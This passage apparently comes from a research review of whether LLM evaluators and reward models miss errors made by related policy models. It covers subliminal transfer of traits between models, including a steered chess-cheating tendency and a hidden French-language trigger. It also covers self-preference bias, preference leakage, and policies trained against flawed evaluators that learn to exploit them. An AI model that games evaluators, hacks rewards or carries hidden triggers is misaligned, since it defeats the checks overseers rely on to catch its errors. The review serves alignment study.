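By this formula, sharing a tenth of training removes about 31% of the disagreement, and sharing half removes 63%. When the models branched late and continued with LoRA instead of full training, their disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. A reward model and a policy could diverge more than these branches did, because their later training has different purposes. These results also measure disagreement between next-character predictions, so they don't show how often one model would accept another's mistakes.

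### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with the same weights can also pick up traits from each other through text that shows no visible sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher produced numbers for a Qwen student.

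In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that instructing the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. This shift also changes which digits the teacher writes, in ways specific to its network. A student with the same network can match those digits by learning the same shift, which also makes it fond of cats. In a different network, the digits and the fondness for cats don't depend on a common shift in the same way.

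The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its fine-tuning, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute part of this. They did transfer a preference to a small model while training all its weights. They also distinguished the ways models can be related more finely than earlier work, using families of small open models that differ in one respect at a time. The table shows how often a student trained on a teacher's numbers ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase when it did.

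| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial random weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial random weights, not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
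| OLMo: training data, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with OLMo: different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so none of these common features is necessary. But models that shared a pretrained model, as a policy and a reward model made from one checkpoint do, showed far more transfer than the rest, including those that shared only their initial random weights or only their training data.

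This advantage depends on the training method. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences passed between most pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for identical ones. Much of this transfer came through the probabilities of animal names, which the teacher supplied even where the text mentioned no animals. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the calculation, some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

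Traits more serious than animal preferences can pass the same way between models that share a base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win was to tamper with the game. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. In another experiment, students partly acquired a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name.

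In all these experiments, the student learns from the teacher's text or from its probabilities for many tokens at once. A reward model usually gives the policy a single number per response, which carries far less information, so subliminal learning doesn't establish that reward models pass on traits through their scores. It applies more directly when one model writes another's training data. (A related risk there is preference leakage, in which an evaluator favours a model that learned from text written by the evaluator itself or by a model related to it.)

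### From a shared leaning to a missed error

If a Gemma policy tends to answer "love" when asked for the greatest thing ever, and a Gemma reward model tends to reward that answer, training will probably strengthen a leaning that no human chose. This is good evidence for the second premise of the argument about related reward models, that they and their policies have common sources. The third premise is about wrong answers that the reward model accepts, and a ranking of values has no wrong answers, "love" included. The cognitive biases are more relevant to that premise, because an anchored estimate can be plainly wrong, but Itzhak and colleagues tested models that answered questions, not models that judged answers.

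Reward models inherit abilities and weaknesses from their base models that affect which errors they catch. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from successive versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one that started from the purely pretrained version chose the better response in 54% of difficult chat comparisons, barely above chance. Starting from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions raised this to 71%. Across the study's 40 base models, scores on several standard benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with the accuracy of the resulting reward models.

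Reward models built on different base models also have different gaps. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same set of preferences, the one built on a pretrained Qwen model scored 68.3 on mathematics and the one built on a pretrained Llama scored 61.2. But both scored 36.2 on prompts with precise instructions, so switching between these base models would not have improved overall accuracy there.

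Such averages can't show whether a reward model misses the errors its own base model makes. Two reward models that both score 36.2 could fail on the same prompts or on largely different ones.

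## Whether an evaluator accepts more errors from a related model

A fair test of the third premise needs a fixed set of wrong answers from several models and a related evaluator for each model, with every evaluator judging the whole set. Suppose a Llama evaluator accepts 50% of a Llama model's wrong answers and 30% of a Qwen model's. The Llama model's errors may be more plausible, and if a Qwen evaluator accepts the same percentages, the gap isn't due to relatedness. But if the Qwen evaluator accepts 40% of each, the two evaluators accept on average 45% of the errors from related models and 35% of the errors from unrelated ones. Neither a lenient evaluator nor a model with plausible errors can explain that 10-point difference.

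Few experiments follow this design in full, and many measure which answers an evaluator prefers instead of which errors it accepts.

### Evaluators that judge their own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match. It tested six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five datasets with known answers, then judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjustment for how lenient each evaluator was and how plausible each model's errors were, all six were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those odds, an evaluator that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

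When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, the model repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79.0% of the time. This suggests that seeing the proposed answer isn't the main reason the evaluator accepts errors. Medical images may be close to a worst case, because checking a claim about a scan often means reading the scan again, whereas checking the solution to an equation can be much easier than finding it. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more of their own errors on medical images than on general ones.

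Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much more variation between evaluators. They gave twelve models tasks where a program could check whether an answer met each requirement. They then divided each evaluator's false-positive rate on its own failures by its average rate on unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1.7 for two Claude models, but close to 1 for several others and 0.83 for the largest Qwen model. On instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly.

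GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5's verdicts on the coding tests were 97% accurate, so it probably accepted very few errors from other models, and dividing by that small number makes the ratio large. Its own programs may also have failed mainly on hard tests that any evaluator would misjudge. The ratio can't rule this out because it uses only one evaluator's verdicts.

### The author or the question

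Research on this subject began with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 preferred their own summaries to those written by people and other models, and that the preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. But a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. On tasks with known answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that much of the self-preference of strong models was justified. Harmful self-preference, in which a model prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions that the evaluator had answered badly.

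Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether an evaluator is more likely to prefer a worse answer if it wrote that answer itself. They repeated four earlier studies in which an evaluator chose between its own answer and a better one, then replaced the evaluator's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the alternative. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better ones, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

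Across all the experiments, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the answer came from another model. Seven of eleven models still favored their own answers significantly more on MMLU, but only two of eleven did on competition mathematics, where some samples had as few as 20 wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had mostly measured uncertainty about hard questions.

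An evaluator can still share a blind spot with the policy it trains, even if its judgments don't depend on who wrote an answer. If it judges badly whenever it can't answer a question itself, it will also judge a related policy badly, because the two fail on many of the same questions. Suppose an evaluator accepts 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't answer and 20% of wrong answers to questions it can. A policy that fails on exactly the questions the evaluator can't answer would get 60% of its errors accepted. An unrelated policy with only half its errors on those questions would get 40% accepted.

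Jin and colleagues' result could arise in the same way. Each model's own errors were all on questions it had got wrong, while some of the other models' errors were on questions it had got right. So in practice, how often an evaluator fails on the same questions as a related model matters more than whether it recognises that model.

### Evaluators from the same family

Most reward models are related to the policy but are not the same model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore compared how well models check their own solutions, solutions from other models in their family, and solutions from models in other families. They used 37 models and nine benchmarks with known answers, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The evaluator received a problem and a solution, reasoned step by step and labelled the solution correct or incorrect.

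To measure how useful an evaluator is, they calculated how much a developer would gain by rejecting solutions and sampling new ones until the evaluator accepted one. If a is the share of solutions that are right, t the share of right solutions that the evaluator accepts, and f its false-positive rate, then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a.

If 60% of a model's solutions are right, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then 82% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the evaluator accepts 50% of the wrong ones instead, the gain falls to 13 points. When Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with up to ten attempts per problem, the actual gains closely matched the calculated ones.

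Checking another family's solutions brought the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of incorrect solutions from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Among Qwen models, training for step-by-step reasoning similarly raised this false-positive rate in self-checking and lowered the gain, but made the models more useful as checkers of other families.

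Some of this contrast may come from how strong the solvers are rather than whether they are related to the evaluator. Models related to a strong evaluator tend to be strong too, and a solver that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. Strong solvers may also make subtler errors. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so many of their remaining errors had already passed a check. However, the models that Lu and colleagues classified as a DeepSeek family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Treating these models as unrelated to a Qwen evaluator would make the difference between families look smaller than it is.

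Lu and colleagues partly avoided these problems in a further analysis that ignored family labels. They measured how similar two models' solutions were in meaning, and found that evaluators accepted more errors from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This held within families (24 pairs) and between them (108 pairs). It also held when they measured similarity by how predictable the solver's text was to the evaluator, after adjusting for solvers whose text was predictable to every model.

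Kim and colleagues studied a simpler evaluator, which marks an answer right if it matches the evaluator's own. They used the most accurate model from each developer on the HELM leaderboard as an evaluator and compared its marks with marks based on the correct answers. The evaluators' marks overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the evaluator's developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

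Both effects follow from how the key works. Suppose the model supplying the key is right on 80% of questions, the model being graded is right on 70%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the average on Helm, the key counts errors as correct on 9% of all questions. It also marks right answers wrong on 5%, so the weaker model scores 74% instead of 70%. If they match on 97% of their shared errors, as two Llama models did, it scores almost 80%. These results rest on known answers, but a real evaluator doesn't have to behave like an answer key. It can detect a mistake it would have made, or accept an answer it would not have given.

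Pombal and colleagues also found that evaluators were too ready to accept answers from other models in their own family. The main evidence against a large family effect comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who found that two models from the same family both accepted a false claim almost as often as two from different families. But no model in that study judged another's answers. The method of reading a model's verdict made a larger difference. Joint acceptance rose from 9.1% to 13.3% when they used the models' yes-or-no answers instead of one type of probe on their internal activations, and from 8.8% to 14.5% when they used the answers instead of the other type. They had adjusted the two methods to call equally many claims true.

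### Similar models from different families

If similarity between models matters more than whether they belong to the same family, a model from an unrelated developer might still be a poor evaluator. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine evaluators and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Every model answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used CAPA to measure similarity between models from their multiple-choice answers. The evaluators marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

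The evaluators gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable evaluators. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for three other evaluators. Similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. Similarity had a larger influence on small evaluators, while the largest ones relied more on accuracy.

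These correlations don't show how many errors the evaluators accepted, but one of Goel and colleagues' examples allows a rough estimate. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%. If the evaluator accepted 90% of right answers from both, it must have accepted

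(0.71 − 0.41 × 0.9) / 0.59 ≈ 58%

of the Qwen model's errors, and by the same calculation about 43% of the Llama model's. The Qwen figure is higher as long as the evaluator accepted the same share of right answers from both and that share was above 47%. This supports the third premise, but it is a single pair, and the models' accuracy on free-text answers may differ from their accuracy on multiple-choice ones.

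The similarity measure has the same limitation. Two models that pick the same wrong option from a list might write different answers if they had no list, and the options may lead them to a shared mistake. Lu and colleagues' results help because they compared the models' written solutions and found an effect in the same direction. Neither study shows that similarity caused the higher scores. As Goel and colleagues point out, showing this would require making a model less similar to an evaluator without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a good way to do that.

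Goel and colleagues also tested weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples to train a larger model. They paired four small models with three larger ones on 15 language tasks. Training on the small models' labels raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' own 79.2%. Training on correct answers instead brought the larger models to 86.3%.

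The larger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes differed from those of their smaller supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but supervisors that are much more accurate than their students also tend to differ from them and can improve them more. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35. Part of the benefit came from knowledge that only the supervisor had. Larger models trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right but the larger model got wrong even after training on correct answers.

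These results depend on known answers. They are a reason to prefer a supervisor whose errors differ from the student's, but they don't show that a similar supervisor does harm. A supervisor with exactly the student's misconceptions couldn't correct them, so the student would improve less, but their shared errors wouldn't necessarily become more frequent.

### A preference for familiar text

Several other experiments show that evaluators favour related models, but don't measure how many errors the evaluators accept. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on text from a model related to the evaluator. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two copies' answers to new questions.

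For each student, let W be the share of comparisons it wins when the model that taught it is the judge, and V its share when the other model is the judge. The student's excess is

(W − M) / M, where M = (W + V) / 2,

and the preference leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If each judge awards its own student 60% of the wins, then W is 60%, V is 40%, and the score is 20%. Li and colleagues varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training text. The last column of the table shows what each score would mean if the students were otherwise evenly matched.

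| The judge's relation to the writer of the training text | Score | Student's wins with the related judge and with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% | 60% and 40% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% | 61% and 39% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
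| Same family but another series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

The bias is weaker when the models are more distantly related, and learning from a model's outputs has a much larger effect than belonging to the same family. But the judges from another series were also older and presumably weaker, which may have made their preferences less consistent. Related models don't always produce a high score either. When Llama 3.3 replaced Gemini, the score for GPT-4o and Llama was between −0.1% and 1.7%. The score only measures how much the two judges disagree, so this could mean that neither favoured its own student or that both had the same preferences.

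The score doesn't use correct answers, so it can't show which judge was wrong. Much of the preference seems to concern style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score was also lowest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer. It was only 5.2% when the student learned from the judge's choices between pairs of answers instead of from text the judge wrote, which is closer to reward modelling.

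Judges can also favour related models when the experiment does not deliberately give them shared training text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge each other's answers to 194 open-ended prompts. When different judges were compared on the same family's answers, every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 7.6 to 8.4 for the rest. Comparing how one judge treated different families largely measured quality, because Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's the worst. On that comparison, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by 16 points, while the Yi judge seemed to have no bias.

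Better answers don't seem to explain the remaining family effect, since controlling for human raters' choices left it intact. Familiarity is a more promising explanation. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in their own family's answers as in other families' answers, and including this in the analysis reduced the family effect by 61%. A preference for familiar text, like one for style, would largely cancel out when all the candidates come from one policy.

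The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which had models rank eight answers to medical questions, judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of family.

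*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that judges from three model families showed no detectable preference for their own family after removing differences in question difficulty and answer quality. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna was, if anything, harsher on its relative, GPT-6 Luna. It found 62% of the required information in GPT-6 Luna's answers, while a Qwen judge found 82%, a wider gap than for any other model they both marked. None of these four results shows how many wrong answers a related evaluator accepts, but together they make it unlikely that every evaluator is lenient towards its own family.

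None of the experiments in this section tested a reward model trained on human preferences. A policy and a reward model that start from the same checkpoint are more closely related than two models of different sizes from the same series, but their later training prepares them for different tasks. Results for models judging themselves may therefore overstate the effect, while results for models from the same family may understate it. Malik and colleagues did compare trained reward models, and found that those from the policy's own lineage produced better policies. If those reward models accepted more errors because of the shared lineage, the harm to benchmark scores was smaller than the lineage's other benefits.

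## What training against an evaluator does to the errors it misses

The false-positive rates in these experiments come from fixed sets of answers by policies that had not trained against the evaluator. Such training favours accepted errors over rejected ones, so the false-positive rate rises even if the evaluator never changes. The policy can therefore learn to make errors that fall in a blind spot it did not share with the evaluator at the start.

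### How accepted errors take over

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the evaluator accepts all of these answers. Another 20% of the policy's answers are errors that the evaluator accepts, and the remaining 70% are errors that it rejects. The evaluator's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is therefore 20/90, or 22%. If training makes each accepted answer ten times as likely relative to each rejected one, the proportions change from 10 : 20 : 70 to 100 : 200 : 70. The policy is now right 27% of the time, but 54% of its answers are accepted errors, and the false-positive rate has risen to 74%.

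Accuracy and undetected errors both rose in this example, but on a question the policy never answers correctly, only undetected errors can rise.

If f is the false-positive rate at the start, and training makes accepted answers M times as likely relative to rejected ones, the new rate is

f′ = fM / (fM + 1 − f).

An evaluator from another lineage might start at 11% instead of 22%. It would reach 55% when M is 10 and 74% when M is 23. If M doubles every ten training steps, it reaches 74% only 12 steps after the first evaluator. In this idealised case, choosing the better evaluator delays the problem but does not prevent it.

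The calculation assumes that the policy makes accepted errors often enough for training to reinforce them, which isn't always true. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained policies on arithmetic using evaluators that consistently misjudged answers with a particular property. In Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, an evaluator that accepted any answer containing "python" left the policy with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under an error-free evaluator. One that accepted answers opening with "Certainly" left it with 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy used the word at the start of training and how much extra reward the word earned. When the evaluator accepted such answers only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

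Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws of this kind in an evaluator for open-ended tasks by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. The policy generally took longer to do so when the feature was rare in good answers early in training. In the other two runs it never did, probably because it hardly ever produced the feature.

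A flaw can also be too local for a policy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that the tests accepted 15.3% of the initial model's programs that a more thorough set of tests rejected, and that about half of those accepted were really wrong. Over 800 training steps, the false positives inflated the reward but did not become more common, and accuracy on other problems didn't suffer. A policy probably learns little from a gap in one problem's tests that it can reuse on other problems.

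When a policy and its evaluator share a blind spot, the policy already makes errors that the evaluator misses, and training can reinforce them. Common ancestry could therefore matter even if training would eventually produce errors that an unrelated evaluator misses too.

### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of their answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each training question, the model wrote four answers and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. After two rounds of 128 questions each, Zhou tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,319 new questions. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20.

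The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows from the evaluator's two error rates. It accepts most of the right answers, all except those covered by its false-negative rate, and it also accepts some wrong ones:

acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

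Before training, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, and the evaluator accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The formula gives

0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.507,

which matches the measured gap of 0.716 − 0.209. After training the gap was 0.735. It can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, here about 0.8, so by the end the evaluator was accepting almost everything.

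Accuracy was this low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, to see what happens when a policy has many errors left to make. With reasoning on, its initial accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was right 89% of the time, acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy. The figure of 0.94 therefore points to a risk on tasks at the limit of a policy's ability, and is a poor guide to how current models do on grade-school maths.

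The same 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone, so it was mostly accepting mistakes that it would not have made itself. The blind spot it shared with the policy was in judging which solutions looked plausible when it was shown them. Zhou's remedy, which makes the evaluator commit to its own answer first, relies on the evaluator's ability to solve the problems alone.

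The policy and the evaluator were one network, so training might have made the evaluator more lenient. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the original model judge the answers to 128 of the test questions. The frozen copy's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the policy made about as many errors as before, so the errors themselves had become easier to accept. The wrong answers were also shorter on average, which rules out padding as the explanation. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap barely moved and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

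Selecting among outputs has a similar effect without any training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with reasoning on, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent contest problems and choose one by its own judgment. With a single program, its acceptance exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. With 16, the excess rose to 0.59, but the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. More candidates gave the model more chances to find a program it would wrongly accept.

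### Whether the errors also pass evaluators from other families

If the policy had only learned to exploit quirks of its own network, a model from another developer should still catch its errors. Zhou tested this by having other models judge the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. The last column of the table shows the increase in the share of errors each evaluator accepted as a fraction of the largest possible increase, because an evaluator that already accepts 76% of errors has little room to get worse.

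| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Increase as a share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |

Every evaluator accepted more errors after training, including the two from other developers that had no part in it. The Llama model was the most resistant, but Gemma did worse than the two larger Qwen models, so the results don't clearly show that model family matters. Llama was also a poor evaluator, accepting only 75% of right answers before training, compared with 96% for the Qwen model.

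After training, 255 more wrong answers passed all three small evaluators (Qwen, Gemma and Llama). In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the policy's answer before training. This is the clearest evidence that training can create new errors that fit a blind spot, as well as multiply errors that already fit one.

Zhou also trained the Qwen policy against the Llama evaluator from the start. On the same 128 questions, the gap after training was 0.40, compared with 0.61 for the policy that judged itself. But the Llama evaluator was stricter to begin with, so the smaller gap may have nothing to do with the evaluator coming from a different model family.

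When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and evaluator, only three of five runs went wrong, with the false-positive rate rising from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. A small Qwen evaluator judged two of these runs and one unaffected run. It accepted more of the errors than before from the two, but no more from the unaffected run. Training against a flawed evaluator can evidently turn out well or badly by chance, so a single run is weak evidence.

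### Policies crossed with evaluators

Zhou's design can't show what makes one evaluator easier to exploit than another. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against eight frozen evaluators, in 42 runs across 12 combinations. Seven of the evaluators judged the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

The table below describes those seven. Accuracy, measured before training, is the probability that the evaluator scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang set each evaluator's threshold to accept 80% of right answers at the start. The last column shows what Wang calls the fooled fraction, the same measure as in the previous table, averaged over steps 101 to 150.

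| Evaluator | Accuracy before training | False-positive rate before | During steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |

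More accurate evaluators tended to be fooled less. Over all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger evaluator was also fooled less than the smaller one.

Among the evaluators with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen, which is from the policy's own family, did best, with a fooled fraction of 0.37, compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. If shared lineage were the main danger, Qwen should have done worst. But it was the most accurate of the three, and that could have offset any harm from the shared lineage.

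Comparing evaluators of similar accuracy removes some of this confusion. Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B all have accuracies between 0.829 and 0.844, and their fooled fractions are 0.82, 0.67 and 0.85. The related evaluator did worse than one unrelated evaluator and about as well as the other. The pattern is much the same for the three evaluators near 0.75, where Llama did better than Qwen and OLMo. These comparisons rest on two to four runs each and mix model sizes, but they give no sign that being related to the policy makes an evaluator much easier to fool.

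Both policies were Qwen models, so Wang's experiment can't show whether a Llama evaluator would also hold up better against a Llama policy. Few researchers have trained policies from other families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

Wang had set out to test a different idea, that a policy exploits an evaluator sooner when the evaluator has only a small advantage in ability over the policy. Two comparisons planned in advance had the opposite result. For example, the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of one half against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen evaluator 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy did against the 7-billion-parameter one, although the 3-billion-parameter evaluator had the larger advantage. With only 12 combinations, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the evaluator's accuracy from that of its advantage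 over the policy.

None of the 12 combinations raised accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, averaged over runs. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained about five points and the smaller one had no clear gain, so the evaluator's errors explain the lack of progress only for the larger policy. When trained against the weakest evaluators, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% with Qwen2.5 1.5B and to 2% with OLMo 2 1B. The arithmetic of selection given earlier can't produce this drop, because it has right answers gaining as much as accepted errors. Wang's reward was a graded score, so a confident wrong answer could score higher than a hesitant right one, and habits learned on one problem could spread to others.

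Most of the accepted errors were ordinary. Of 220 answers Wang examined, 127 had planning errors, such as a missing step; 54 had an arithmetic slip; and 28 had a misread quantity. Arithmetic slips were no more common under weaker evaluators. Wang also examined 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training, and the fooled fractions on these were close to the overall ones. So the false-positive rate rose mainly because the policy's wrong answers to the same problems became more likely to be accepted, rather than because it failed different problems.

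Evaluators from other model families accepted Wang's errors less readily than Zhou's. When Llama 3.2 3B judged errors that had fooled the weakest Qwen evaluator, its fooled fraction was 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other, where the negative value means that it accepted fewer errors than before. For errors that had fooled the two stronger Qwen evaluators, the fraction was between 0.07 and 0.36, a range that includes the 0.17 for Zhou's Llama evaluator. A policy may be able to fool a weak evaluator with errors that other evaluators would not find plausible, but may need more generally plausible errors to fool a stronger one.

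### Evaluators that check lists of criteria

Mathematics has known answers, so an experimenter can always count the errors an evaluator misses. For open-ended tasks, developers often give the evaluator a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, and reward the policy for the criteria it meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B this way on medical and scientific questions. One evaluator was weak (GPT-4o-mini) and the other strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Both came from OpenAI, so neither belonged to the policy's model family.

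To find the evaluator's errors, they compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly satisfied according to the evaluator that all three reference models rejected. Under the weak evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under the strong evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved like the smaller one when they trained against the weak evaluator on medical questions.

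Undetected errors multiplied in these runs even though the policy and its evaluator came from different developers. The evaluator's quality made a large difference, as it did in Wang's experiment.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of cases the evaluator had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, in 35% it had credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it had accepted a related but different point. The weak evaluator made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. They conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of checking against rubrics in general more than blind spots of a particular model. The evidence for this is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because both evaluators had the same developer and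 one model, GPT-5.4, wrote the descriptions from which the categories came.

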